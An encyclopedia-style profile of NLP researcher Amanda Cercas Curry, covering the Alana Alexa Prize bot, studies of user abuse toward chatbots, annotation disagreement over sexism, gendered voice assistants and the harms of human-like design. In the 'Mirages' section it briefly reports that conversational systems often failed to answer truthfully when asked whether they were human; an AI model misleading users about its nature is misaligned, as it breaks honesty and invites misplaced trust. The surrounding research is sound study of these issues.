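# Amanda Cercas Curry: career and research on conversational AI, from Heriot-Watt to CENTAI

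## Career and collaborators

Amanda Cercas Curry researches natural language processing (NLP), the field of building and studying computer systems that handle human language. Most of her work is on conversational systems, programs that talk with people in text or speech, from rule-based chatbots to voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. She earned her PhD at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Bocconi University in Milan, and by February 2026 was publishing from the CENTAI Institute in Turin. She publishes as Cercas Curry but appears as Amanda Curry in news articles and on some of her own web pages.

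Her early papers deal with user abuse, the insults, threats and sexual harassment that people direct at conversational systems. That work led her to study anthropomorphism, in which designers give machines human traits or users see such traits in them. Much of her later work is about large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and the people they serve badly. Some of these papers look at socioeconomic status (SES), a person's position in society measured by income, education and occupation. Others reveal models' stereotypes through emotion attribution, in which a model predicts what emotion a given person would feel in a given situation.

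On her website, Curry places herself between NLP and human-computer interaction and describes her interest in ethics as strongly feminist. She uses the empirical methods of both fields to study ideas from philosophy, sociolinguistics and psychology.

### Edinburgh and the Alexa Prize

Cercas Curry did her doctoral work in Heriot-Watt's Interaction Lab under Verena Rieser, a professor of computer science who works on conversational AI. Her user page on the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) wiki, *User:Amandacurry*, also lists Arash Eshghi as a supervisor. According to the page, she first worked on the automatic evaluation of open-domain systems, which can chat about any topic, and later on detecting and reducing abuse.

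Researchers in natural language generation (NLG), the part of NLP in which systems produce text, often rely on automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words in the output also occur in a version that a person wrote. Such scores are easy to compute, but they are useful only if they rise when people would find the text better. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2017) tested this on data-driven systems, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They compared a wide range of scores, some based on word counts and some newer ones based on grammar, with human judgements of the same texts. The match was weak and varied with the dataset and the system. However, the scores were reliable when averaged over a whole system, and they could help developers find the cases where a system did badly.

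Open-ended chat is even harder to grade, because almost any remark has many acceptable replies. In *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) describe how Amazon had users rate the bots in the Alexa Prize, a yearly university competition it launched in 2016. Each team had to build a "socialbot" that could converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5. From 16 May 2018, any Alexa customer in the United States could say "Alexa, let's chat" and reach one of eight bots, without learning which university had built it. Customers could stop at any time. Alexa then asked them for a spoken rating and an optional comment, and Amazon passed both to the team.

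Academics rarely had data like this. Other dialogue contests of the time used typed text, and either set the speakers a task or gave them a character to play. Here, members of the public spoke to the bots about whatever they wanted, with no experimenter in the room, for more than 60,000 hours over the 2018 contest. A team could also split users between two versions of its bot and compare the ratings.

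Heriot-Watt reached the final in 2017 and again in 2018 with Alana, a bot named after Alan Turing. Cercas Curry led the 2018 team. According to Amazon's *Alexa, tell me more*, she was the only woman leading one of the three finalist teams, and she worked on the bot's persona and on ranking its possible replies. Working on the persona meant giving Alana a favourite film, a favourite food and a sense of humour, and keeping its answers consistent. She told Amazon that a conversation flows better when a bot "sounds a bit more like a human". Five years later she co-authored "Mirages", a paper on the harms that human-like design can cause.

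*Alana v2*, by Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues, describes Alana as an ensemble of smaller bots, some rule-based and some data-driven. The system first analysed what the user had said. It expanded a bare "yes" into the full sentence it stood for, worked out whom "he" referred to, and linked names to entries in Wikidata, an open database of facts. If a name could mean two things, Alana asked which one the user meant. The bots then proposed replies. One drew on news articles, another on Wikipedia, and another on humorous Reddit comments. A hand-written bot called Persona answered questions about Alana and dealt with sensitive subjects such as suicide. Alana chose which reply to give using a priority list, in which the bot for profanity came first.

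Users gave Alana an average of 3.4 out of 5 over the semi-finals, in conversations of about 11 turns. The team also switched parts of the system off for roughly a week at a time to measure their effect on ratings. The baseline rating, from the end of the 2017 contest, was 3.56. The rating was 3.51 without Persona, 3.45 without Eliza (a simple rule-based bot that responded when the others could not), and 3.41 without either. These small gaps are weak evidence because the baseline comes from a different period, but they suggest that hand-written rules still contributed a good deal to Alana's ratings. Alana finished third and won $50,000, according to Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California, Davis* (2018). The winning bot's conversations in the final lasted just under ten minutes on average, so no team reached the 20-minute goal.

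The contest mattered more to her career because it led her to switch her PhD to the abuse of conversational systems. Part of her job was to read transcripts to find where conversations had gone wrong. Jeraj (2021), in *Does how you talk to your AI assistant matter?*, reports that she expected bugs and missing functions but found people insulting the bot, sexually harassing it and even threatening it with rape. She explained that "we tend to apply the same social scripts that we have with humans" to anything with human characteristics. Jeraj's date of 2019 for the project is a little late, because the contest took place in 2018, and that same year Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), in *#MeToo Alexa*, were already comparing how conversational systems respond to sexual harassment.

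The 2018 version of Alana had its own abuse detector. The team estimated that around 5% of the interactions in the previous year's contest contained profanity or abuse, and it trained the detector on about 82,000 user remarks. Team members served as annotators, labelling 4,050 of these by hand. On the test data, the detector was right every time it flagged a remark as sexual or hateful, but it caught only 5% of such remarks and 18% of general insults. Cercas Curry and colleagues had put precision first because a false alarm could confuse users and make them leave. That was a sensible choice in a contest that runs on user ratings.

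Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, then funded a project at the Interaction Lab through Scotland's AI for Good programme. Rieser led the project, and Cercas Curry was its PhD student. The project started from a 2019 report in which UNESCO criticised companies for modelling their voice assistants on young, submissive women. The team planned to detect abusive speech, test firmer replies to it and design new personas that would discourage abuse. It also promised to study public perception and produce tools and guidelines for developers. The partners included the speech synthesis company CereProc and Equate Scotland.

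### Milan and Turin

Cercas Curry was still a doctoral student in September 2021, and *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), a paper from that November, gives her address as the Interaction Lab. By 2023 she was working with MilaNLP, Dirk Hovy's research group at Bocconi. That year she was first author of the group's entry to a shared task, a contest in which many teams build systems for the same problem, in this case detecting sexism online. In *MilaNLP at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Cercas Curry, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) combined several classifiers and found the combination more robust than any one of them. They also noticed that many of their system's supposed mistakes were debatable, which raised the question of whether hate speech has objectively correct labels, a question she returned to the following year.

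Amanda Cercas Curry's staff profile at Bocconi University lists her as a Postdoctoral Research Fellow whose main interest is open-domain conversational systems and their social impact. She has also been a fellow of Bocconi's Institute for European Policymaking, where her listed interests also include AI regulation.

CENTAI, her affiliation in 2026, is a company that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo set up with a team of AI researchers in June 2022. According to Intesa Sanpaolo's *Introducing CENTAI, Advanced Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence Based in Turin* (2022), the bank holds 49% of it, the institute's scientific members control the other 51%, and the staff numbers about fifty researchers. They work from the bank's skyscraper in Turin. CENTAI develops data analysis and AI methods for the bank and for outside firms. It belongs to a consortium against financial crime with the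 city's two main universities, according to Intesa Sanpaolo's *Turin Hosts First International Special Day on AI for Financial Crime Fight* (2023). Mario Rasetti, who chaired its scientific committee at the launch, also spoke of basic research into the foundations of AI, drawing on natural language theory, cognitive science and neuroscience.

Cercas Curry continued to study social class after moving to CENTAI. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026), which lists her at CENTAI, continues a line of work she had pursued with Hovy since at least 2024. Her website still described her as a MilaNLP postdoc in June 2026, but the page was probably out of date, since its projects correspond to papers from 2024.

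### The people she works with

According to her page in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of NLP publications, Cercas Curry's most frequent co-authors are Rieser, with 11 joint entries, and Hovy, with 10. These counts include co-edited volumes. Rieser and Hovy appear together on only two entries, a 2024 workshop volume and a 2025 paper about how consistently annotators label the same item twice.

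Rieser provided the conversational systems and access to their users. She and her colleague Oliver Lemon advised the Alana team, and she was a principal investigator on a later public grant for designing conversational assistants that reduce gender bias.

Hovy studied linguistics in Marburg before taking a PhD at the University of Southern California. The selected works in his *Curriculum Vitae* include many papers on how speakers' traits affect language technology. In one from 2015, software for labelling parts of speech did worse on text by older authors. Cercas Curry studies the same kind of question in her work on social class.

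Gavin Abercrombie, who has six joint entries with Cercas Curry, connects the Edinburgh and Milan groups. Hovy supervised his master's thesis in Copenhagen on sarcasm detection, which partly examined the effects of labelling by hand. Abercrombie then wrote a PhD in Manchester on parliamentary debates, joined Heriot-Watt in 2020 to work on the gender bias grant, and visited MilaNLP in 2021–22. He has helped organise several workshops on "perspectivist" NLP, which treats disagreement between annotators as information about the annotators and the text, rather than averaging it away as older practice would. His experience with labels is relevant to nearly everything he and Cercas Curry have written about abuse.

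Zeerak Talat has four joint entries with Cercas Curry and a longer history in hate speech research. In 2016 Talat, then publishing as Zeerak Waseem, wrote a paper with Hovy on which features of a tweet help predict hate speech. Talat's papers with Cercas Curry start in 2023 and range more widely, covering anthropomorphism, the difference between hate and offence, and social class.

Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco is her most frequent newer collaborator, with eight joint entries, all from 2024 and 2025. Their main theme is emotion. Plaza-del-Arco was first author of a review of 154 publications on emotion analysis and of two studies that test LLMs for emotional stereotypes about gender and religion. Alba Curry worked on all three. She has five joint entries in total, which the Anthology splits between two spellings of her name. She trained outside computing, and in 2021 was a doctoral student in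 comparative literature at the University of California, working on anger in ancient China and Greece. That background is useful in a field that tends to treat emotions as labels to predict. She and Cercas Curry alone wrote a 2023 paper against empathetic conversational AI.

### Podcast and workshops

Several of these people first appeared on *Let's Chat Ethics*, the podcast that Cercas Curry started with her friend Oriana Medlicott in September 2020. The early episodes covered the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, one principle at a time. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Let's Chat Ethics* lists Talat as a guest on two episodes in early 2021, about why online hate speech is so hard to combat, and Hovy as a guest in February 2023, about ChatGPT. In July 2021, Alba Curry used a science fiction story by Cordwainer Smith to discuss what kind of happiness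 emotion AI is aiming for. She and Cercas Curry returned to this concern in their 2023 paper, warning of a "one-noted happiness" in which negative emotions are absent.

The episode notes for *Let's Chat Ethics* mostly list topics rather than the opinions given in the recordings. But the notes from December 2020 describe Google's firing of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru as "controversial and wrongful", and those from June 2023 describe media excitement about sentient AI as a distraction from existing risks and ethical problems. Because these notes are written on behalf of the programme, they are weaker evidence of Cercas Curry's own position than her papers or her interview with Jeraj. The show returned in January 2025 after two long breaks, and its latest episode on Apple Podcasts is dated 27 March 2025.

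Her organising work has been closer to her research. In 2024 she co-edited the proceedings of Safety4ConvAI, the third workshop on safety for conversational AI, with Rieser, Hovy, Tanvi Dinkar, Giuseppe Attanasio and Ioannis Konstas. "Safety" in this line of research mainly concerns whether a system's replies could harm the person using it. Abercrombie lists two 2022 papers on the subject among his own. One offers a toolkit for measuring the safety of open-domain systems, and the other grades the risk when a conversational system handles a medical question. Alana's hand-written replies about suicide were an early, practical example of the same concern.

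She was also an editor for the third and fourth workshops on bridging human-computer interaction and NLP, in 2024 and 2025, alongside Su Lin Blodgett, Diyi Yang and others.

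## How chatbots should respond to abuse, and who decides what counts as abuse

Once the Alana team knew that users were harassing the bot, it had to decide how Alana should reply. In *#MeToo* (2018), Cercas Curry and Rieser looked at how other systems handled the problem. They worried that people who get used to harassing a chatbot might treat other people worse, though they did not think that insults hurt the chatbot itself. Their evidence was indirect and came from older research on how people treat media, studies of violent video games, and reports of children learning bad manners from voice assistants. Three years later, in *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry and colleagues gave reasons for concern that do not depend on such a link. They wrote that the abuse matters because it mimics the harassment women suffer, and because submissive replies from female assistants, which UNESCO had criticised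 in 2019, reinforce sexist stereotypes.

### What chatbots said to harassers in 2018

Cercas Curry and Rieser estimated that 4% of 360,000 Alexa Prize conversations contained sexually explicit remarks. They condensed a sample of these remarks into 35 prompts: questions about gender and sexuality such as "Are you gay?", sexual comments, sexualised insults, and requests for sex. They put the prompts to Alexa, Siri, Google Home and Cortana, to four rule-based bots, and to several data-driven systems, one of which they had trained themselves. They also tested some chatbots built for sexual conversation, as examples of what an ordinary assistant should not do. Two annotators sorted the 689 replies by type.

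The commercial assistants often answered questions about gender directly, but mostly evaded sexual comments and insults by giving search results, staying silent or saying "I don't know". Siri was the exception and often told users off for insults. The rule-based bots varied more. Eliza usually turned the question back on the user, while Alice tended to play along or flirt. The data-driven systems mostly produced nonsense, but their coherent replies could sound flirtatious or insult the user in return.

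The data-driven systems might have learned to respond badly from the human conversations in their training data. To test this, Cercas Curry and Rieser trained a small model on 20,000 pairs of Reddit messages after filtering out profanity, largely with a hand-made list of swear words. The model still gave flirtatious-sounding replies. When asked about the size of its breasts, it answered "How about you ask me?" They concluded that data bias was not the cause, and that the problem had more to do with how people construct meaning from context.

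The experiment showed that removing swear words is not enough, but it does not support such a broad conclusion. A list of swear words cannot catch innuendo, flirting or the assumption that women should be agreeable, because people can express all of these politely. The researchers also did not train the same model on unfiltered messages, so it is unclear how much the filter helped.

Their own explanation still has some merit. In their next study, the same model answered "I love watching porn" with "Please tell me more about that!" Cleaner data would not prevent a reply like this, because it is flirtatious only in response to the prompt and would be harmless after almost any other remark. To avoid it, the system has to recognise the harassment first. By 2019 Cercas Curry and Rieser had concluded, more narrowly, that data-driven systems need better ways to control their output.

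### Which replies people found appropriate

In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Cercas Curry and Rieser asked 472 crowd workers to judge the replies. This time they searched 600,000 conversations for abusive keywords and found abuse in about 5%. They wrote 109 prompts and collected 2,441 replies in July and August 2018, from nearly the same set of systems as before. The workers saw a prompt with four replies at a time and scored how appropriate each reply was against a reference, where "appropriate" meant acceptable behaviour in a workplace. The researchers left out incoherent replies and dropped raters who usually gave the adult bots high marks, because those raters were probably careless or unsuitable.

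| Rank | Type of reply | Mean score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polite refusal | 0.480 |
| 2 | No answer | 0.445 |
| 3 | Joke that does not encourage the user | 0.429 |
| 4 | "I don't know" | 0.429 |
| 5 | Telling the user off | 0.423 |
| 6 | Changing the subject | 0.414 |
| 7 | Playing along | 0.408 |
| 8 | Humorous refusal | 0.406 |
| 9 | Avoiding a direct answer | 0.401 |
| 10 | Search results | 0.391 |
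| 11 | Flirtation | 0.344 |
| 12 | Retaliation | 0.341 |

These ranks come from the study's results table. In the text, the researchers rank telling the user off and "I don't know" joint third. The difference hardly matters, since third and fifth place are only 0.006 apart and most of the middle categories do not differ significantly, though the top and bottom ranks are more certain.

Raters' preferences also depended on what the user had said. They ranked polite refusal first for everything except sexual requests, where they slightly preferred an indirect answer. Telling the user off ranked third for insults but only eighth for questions about gender or sexuality. Jokes ranked second for those questions and eighth for sexual comments.

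People liked polite refusals best, but few of the systems used them. Alexa politely refused 2% of the time and Cortana 17%. Alley, a bot for English learners, was the top-rated system and politely refused 31% of the time. The model trained on "clean" Reddit data scored 0.379, level with two of the adult bots, and 44% of its replies sounded flirtatious. Data-driven systems did badly even though the researchers had removed their incoherent replies.

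The study also found that raters aged 45 and over ranked jokes last, at 0.308, while every younger group scored them above 0.42. Men and women barely differed. However, these comparisons rest on the 190 raters whose demographic details were usable, 130 of them men, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they ran. The finding about jokes justifies a larger study, but it is too weak a basis for designing assistants differently for older people.

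### Which replies stop abuse

Raters in the 2019 study judged other people's conversations, and a reply that seems appropriate to an onlooker may have no effect on the abusive user. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledged this and planned a test with real users. A Stanford team ran such a test on its own Alexa Prize bot between May and August 2020. In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (2021), Li, Soylu and Manning measured how often users offended again after the bot's first response, across 13,276 conversations.

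When the bot only declined politely ("I'd rather not talk about that"), 92% of users offended again. That fell to 47% when it declined and then asked about something else, such as the user's favourite musician. When it asked users why they had said it, 95% offended again. Polite refusal, ranked the most appropriate reply in 2019, did little to stop repeat abuse unless the bot also changed the topic.

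Li and colleagues worried that a bot that moves on smoothly might teach users that their remarks go unnoticed. In their experiment, 47% of users offended again when the bot told them the remark was inappropriate and then changed the topic, the same share as when it politely refused and changed the topic. A bot can therefore object to abuse without making it more likely to continue, at least within the same conversation. The experiment cannot show whether users behaved better the next day or towards other people.

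These results all come from systems that predate the current LLM assistants. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable test on eight models in July 2026. They asked each model for help with a harmless task, such as debugging code, and became more abusive over five messages. They ran 48 of these conversations with each model, half in English and half in Chinese.

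The models differed sharply by the last message. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the conversation in 24 of the 48 cases, usually with a short closing line and never with an objection to the user's tone. GPT-5.6 Sol ended it in 15 cases, and Claude Fable 5 in none. Claude objected to the abuse in 47 cases and always offered to continue later, but did some of the requested work in only 7. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44 cases and GPT-5.5 in 38, and both also usually objected to the abuse.

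In 2018, most systems did not seem to recognise harassment. Many of the 2026 models clearly do, and their differences look more like differences of policy. But Guey and colleagues used abusive messages written for the test rather than remarks from real users. They also did not ask people which reaction they preferred or test whether any reaction made users stop. The questions that Cercas Curry and Rieser raised in 2019 are still largely open for current assistants.

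In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), Zeng, Hasan and He analysed 777,453 English chatbot conversations from 2023 and found that users were more likely to be hostile right after the assistant apologised. The users may only have been annoyed by the mistakes that prompted the apologies. Models that apologised more often received less hostility overall.

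### How ConvAbuse measured abuse

A chatbot has to detect abuse before it can choose a good reply. In 2021 most systems still relied on keyword lists, and researchers who wanted something better usually had to train it on Twitter posts or Wikipedia comments. *ConvAbuse* gave them real conversations with chatbots. Cercas Curry and colleagues took 6,837 user remarks from conversations with three bots: Alana; CarbonBot, which tried to sell carbon offsets to air travellers on Facebook Messenger; and a version of ELIZA, the 1960s imitation of a psychotherapist.

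The researchers recruited eight gender studies students as annotators, six women and two non-binary people. At least three annotators read each remark along with the lines before it and graded it from +1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) to −3 (strongly abusive, with incitement to hatred or violence). They also recorded the target and type of any abuse, and whether it was explicit. The researchers published every annotator's label as well as the majority label, because majority voting can erase minority views.

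Abuse of chatbots differed from abuse on social media. The system itself was the target in 92% of cases, whereas in one Twitter dataset only 47% of abusive posts were aimed at the person the user was talking to. Sexual harassment made up about 40% of the chatbot abuse and sexism another 19%. Attacks on sexual orientation, disability or origin, which are common on Twitter, were very rare.

Alana, which had a female name and voice, received more sexual harassment than the other two systems. The female voice may explain the difference, but so may the systems' different purposes and the age of the ELIZA conversations, which date from 2002 to 2007. About a fifth of all labels were for abusive remarks, but this share doesn't reliably show how common abuse is, because the researchers deliberately included extra Alana and ELIZA conversations that contained suspicious keywords.

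The team then tested detectors using the F1 score, which falls when a system raises false alarms or misses abuse. A keyword list scored 55 out of 100 and Perspective, a commercial tool, scored 74. The best result was 88.96, from a version of the language model BERT trained on ConvAbuse and given the chatbot's previous line. The same kind of model trained on Twitter data scored 38. Training on Wikipedia comments worked nearly as well as training on ConvAbuse, but only with about 40 times as much data.

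Zeng and colleagues found the same difference between chatbots and social media. Their list of hostile phrases agreed only weakly with OpenAI's moderation labels. Of the messages that only the moderation tool flagged for harassment or hate, just 8% were hostile to the assistant, and most of the rest asked it to write something offensive. At least one detector flagged about 5% of user messages, but after correcting a narrower count for false alarms, the researchers put mistreatment of the assistant at 0.9%. The 5% figure from 2019 also came from keywords, so it should be treated with some caution too, although that study counted whole conversations from a different population.

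### Who decides what is sexist

These scores all depend on human labels, and the ConvAbuse annotators did not always agree. Their agreement on whether a remark was abusive was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.84 for sexual harassment, 0.63 for sexism, and only 0.26 for whether the abuse was explicit. Some annotators considered all sexual harassment sexist and others did not.

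Cercas Curry faced the problem again in a 2023 contest for detecting sexism online, for which Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) had provided 20,000 labelled comments. The MilaNLP entry came ninth at separating sexist posts from the rest, with an F1 score of 86.2, 1.3 points behind the winner. In *MilaNLP at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), Cercas Curry, Attanasio and colleagues reviewed the entry's mistakes and thought many of the official labels were wrong. One post labelled sexist was a headline about moving asylum seekers out of a camp on the Greek island of Lesbos. Another, labelled not sexist, predicted that a woman would cheat on her husband and end up "fat, miserable and probably a single mother".

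They checked only their system's mistakes, so they could not say how many labels were wrong overall. They called sexism subjective and suggested that future systems model the disagreement between annotators.

A year later, in *Subjective Isms?* (2024), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat argued that sexism is not subjective. They separate whether a remark offends someone from whether it is sexist or racist, two questions that annotation schemes often merge. Offence depends on the person, and only they can know whether they feel it. A remark is sexist or racist if it draws on a prejudice or stereotype about a group. Stereotypes are shared, and researchers can catalogue the ones that exist in a given culture at a given time. So there is a right answer to whether a remark is sexist or racist, although it can change as society does. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with "women need to be protected"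 may not be offended, but is mistaken if they conclude that the remark contains no stereotype.

Annotators' views on sexism or racism therefore do not all deserve equal weight. Cercas Curry and colleagues give two reasons why people misjudge prejudice. Some agree with a statement and do not want to think of themselves as prejudiced. Others lack the experience to notice the prejudice, which no guidelines can make up for. They cite a study in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at recognising anti-Black racism. They recommend labelling hate and offence separately, recruiting people with relevant experience, and letting annotators say when they lack it.

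Outside research gives the first reason some support. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) describes work by Roussos and Dovidio, who found that people with more anti-Black prejudice were less likely to see hate speech against Black people as a hate crime. Counting their votes equally builds some of that prejudice into a dataset's labels.

The second reason is harder to put into practice. The annotators of ConvAbuse had studied gender, and most were women, yet sexism was among the things they agreed on least. Shared experience evidently does not ensure agreement on difficult cases. Cercas Curry and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to recruit the right annotators, or even to know which characteristics they should have. They also say that a society's norms define what is racist or sexist, but they want marginalised groups to be able to name discrimination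 that others fail to recognise. These two standards will conflict whenever a society takes a stereotype for granted.

Separate labels don't guarantee agreement either. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes a project in which annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. Agreement was 0.39 for English and 0.17 for German, where 1 is perfect. But annotators gave each tweet only one label, so the project does not fully test the 2024 proposal. In Cercas Curry's view, a remark can be hateful, offensive, both or neither, so annotators should answer two separate questions.

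### The case for keeping disagreement

Barbara Plank, an NLP researcher, makes the opposing case in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). Plank argues that people often label a text differently because it is ambiguous or has more than one reasonable reading, and that a system trained on a single answer loses this information. In a 2022 talk, Plank listed ConvAbuse among the datasets with such variation.

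The argument for keeping every label is strongest when nobody knows in advance whose judgement is best. Later researchers can then give more weight to women's judgements of sexism, compare groups, or discard careless work. Keeping only the majority label permanently erases the minority's judgement. Even researchers who believe there is a right answer can lose it this way, because two annotators who miss a prejudice can outvote one who sees it. The annotators for *HateDay* (2024), a collection of tweets in several languages, were trained to follow strict guidelines, but a majority vote still settled each label.

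Cercas Curry and Plank therefore both oppose the majority vote, and *Subjective Isms?* does not require any labels to be deleted. They disagree about how to use the labels. Suppose one annotator in three calls a remark sexist. Someone who takes all three views as valid would train a system to report that about a third of readers find it sexist. Cercas Curry would first ask whether that one annotator has recognised a stereotype the others missed, and if so, would call the remark sexist. The two approaches can lead to different replies from a chatbot that has to decide whether to object.

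Both approaches assume that a label reflects what the annotator thinks. In *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, including Cercas Curry, tested that assumption by asking people to label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people completed the study, labelling 50 texts for each of four tasks, which ranged from spotting offensive language to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their two answers matched only 74% of the time overall, and the figure for offensive language was almost identical. Two different people agreed almost as often, 67% of the time.

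The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary material. Still, an earlier study of hate speech labels, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, found about the same rate. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers, out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves, and *ConvAbuse* was the only one on abusive language.

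They had hoped that repeated labels would separate real differences of opinion from confusion. If people disagree with each other but give the same answers each time, they presumably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the text is probably ambiguous or the task too hard. The idea is sensible, but the experiment did not confirm it. When two trained researchers tried to sort the texts into subjective and ambiguous, they often disagreed, and their categories did not match the pattern of labels.

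Some of the variation that Plank wants to preserve may just be a person answering differently on another day. Likewise, an annotator who misses a sexist remark may be tired rather than prejudiced or inexperienced. Asking annotators for their reasons could help distinguish these causes. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues had annotators reflect on how their own position shaped their judgements. This revealed things that a form recording age and gender would miss and led some annotators to change their minds, but it was also more emotionally demanding. That demand matters particularly when labelling abuse, because the people best placed to recognise it are often its targets.

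## Human-like design, gendered voices and simulated empathy

Users aimed some of the worst abuse at Alana's female persona. *I'd Blush if I Could*, a report UNESCO published in May 2019 with the EQUALS Skills Coalition, which encourages women and girls to work in technology, examined why so many assistants have female personas. The title was Siri's reply to users who called it a "bitch", which Apple had toned down by that April. UNESCO argued that assistants presented as obliging young women influence how people speak to women and how they expect women to respond. According to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, UNESCO blamed the shortage of women in technical teams and advised companies to stop making assistants female by default.

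Companies defended their choice with market research in which people found female voices more helpful and male voices more trustworthy. Cercas Curry and her colleagues first asked members of the public what they wanted, then compared what companies said about their assistants with how people talked about those assistants.

### What people wanted and what they said

Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser (2020), in *Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes*, describe a two-day online workshop they held with the Royal Society of Edinburgh. They asked participants to draw Alexa as they imagined it, and then their ideal assistant. One person drew Alexa as a black box used for surveillance, and another as a glamorous woman in an evening dress. The ideal assistants included a man holding a "no bullshit" sign and a piece of jewellery shaped like an octopus, which could make people laugh and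 give them advice.

Of the 128 people who registered, 72 attended and 34 filled in a questionnaire. Eleven of the 34 wanted a robotic voice (32.4%), nine a gender-neutral one (26.5%), seven a female one (20.6%) and four a male one (11.8%). The researchers call the robotic voice the majority choice, but fewer than half chose it, and it takes the robotic and gender-neutral voices together to reach 20 of the 34. Of the existing chatbots the researchers examined, however, 71% had female voices. A human identity was more popular than an animal or a robot, so participants did not reject human-like design altogether. The researchers found no consensus and suggested letting people configure their own assistants.

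The sample was small, and most workshop participants were women. Participants also heard from one of the UNESCO report's authors. The researchers did this deliberately because they wanted informed opinions, but it means the answers are little evidence of what the wider public wants. Letting people choose may not satisfy UNESCO, because many users could still choose an obliging young woman.

By 2021 the companies were denying that their assistants had a gender. Apple and Google told developers not to gender their assistants, while Amazon wrote in its guidelines that "Alexa isn't a person, but she has a persona". Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) tested these claims in *Alexa, Google, Siri*. They collected 39,123 reviews and Reddit posts and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant. They also asked each assistant 100 personal questions, such as "Do you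 have kids?", and had two annotators mark replies that suggested feelings or human activities.

| Assistant | Pronouns: "she" or "her" | Pronouns: "it" | Human-like replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 70–77% | 20–27% | 22% |
| Google Assistant | 11–37% | 55–80% | 47% |
| Siri | 81% | 11% | 12% |

The ranges show differences between websites. Users mostly called Alexa and Siri "she", whatever the companies said. Google Assistant gave by far the most human-like replies, yet it was the only one that users mostly called "it". The researchers think its neutral name is the likely reason, which is plausible but can't be confirmed by comparing three products that differ in many ways. Siri's failure to answer 63% of the questions can explain its low score.

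The researchers found only weak evidence that the assistants' wording was stereotypically female, so names and voices seem to matter more, although the researchers did not know how many users had chosen a male voice. Pronouns are also an imperfect measure of what people believe, since someone may call Alexa "she" simply because Alexa is a woman's name. Still, the results fit Rieser's remark to Jeraj that "as soon as you anthropomorphise you also have the problem of gender".

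### The case against human-like cues

In *Mirages* (2023), Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues extended the concern from gender to every way a conversational system can seem human. They drew on psychological research suggesting that people see human traits in machines mostly without thinking. Treating a system as a person makes its behaviour seem easier to predict and can meet a need for company, so lonely people may be especially prone to it. Cercas Curry later found that people of lower socioeconomic status also tend to address LLMs more as they would a person.

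A combination of features makes a system human-like. The researchers compare the effect to a portrait, in which separate lines and patches of paint together form a face. Listeners infer age, gender and personality from a system's voice, and hesitations such as "um" make the voice more convincing. Google used such hesitations in Duplex, a system that holds phone conversations, and people believed they were talking to a human.

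Other cues are in what the system says. It may express opinions, claim to have a family or a favourite food, apologise for mistakes, sympathise with the user, or just say "I". Alana's persona had many such cues. The researchers also cite work by Gros and colleagues, who found that systems usually failed to answer truthfully when asked whether they were human.

Style also matters, because a consistent character and pleasantries, which convey no information, make a system sound sociable. Finally, designers and users give systems human roles. For example, an assistant that puts up with insults resembles a servant, and a chatbot that offers a diagnosis resembles a doctor.

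Removing human-like cues can have a drawback. A phrase like "I'm not sure, but..." sounds human, but it may also stop people from trusting a doubtful answer. The researchers recognise this conflict without resolving it.

The researchers give an example of how to rewrite a chatbot's reply. A user asks a chatbot whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. The chatbot correctly answers that it has no body or feelings, and adds, "I understand that many people enjoy" the warmth. But "I", "my skin" and "understand" still suggest that someone is speaking. The researchers replace "I" with "generative language models", and "I understand" with "the data used to develop this model suggests". The new reply gives the same information and its source, but it is stiffer, and the researchers did not test whether people find it less human or trust it less.

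The first harm the researchers discuss is misplaced trust. People may believe an answer because it sounds natural, rely on the system too much, or even follow dangerous advice. Children, older people, people who are ill and those who don't know the subject are at greater risk. The researchers also share UNESCO's concern about stereotypes of women. Language technology works best for white, affluent American speakers, so other people have to change how they speak to use it. The researchers think this gets worse when companies present the machine as an authority.

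They do not call for a ban on every human-like feature, and they worry much less about people shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner than about a chatbot that its makers call "social" or "empathetic". They want developers to consider which cues suit each product, to question the old goal of imitating people, and to avoid describing software with words like "know" and "think". They also point to research recommending voices that people can recognise as artificial.

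*Mirages* is a position paper with no experiments of its own. It cites a good deal of evidence that certain cues make systems seem human, including its authors' 2021 study. It offers less evidence that these cues cause harm. On trust, it relies mainly on Chiesurin and colleagues, who found that natural-sounding replies can make people trust an answer without good reason. The paper acknowledges that the field had no way to measure individual cues and relate them to particular risks.

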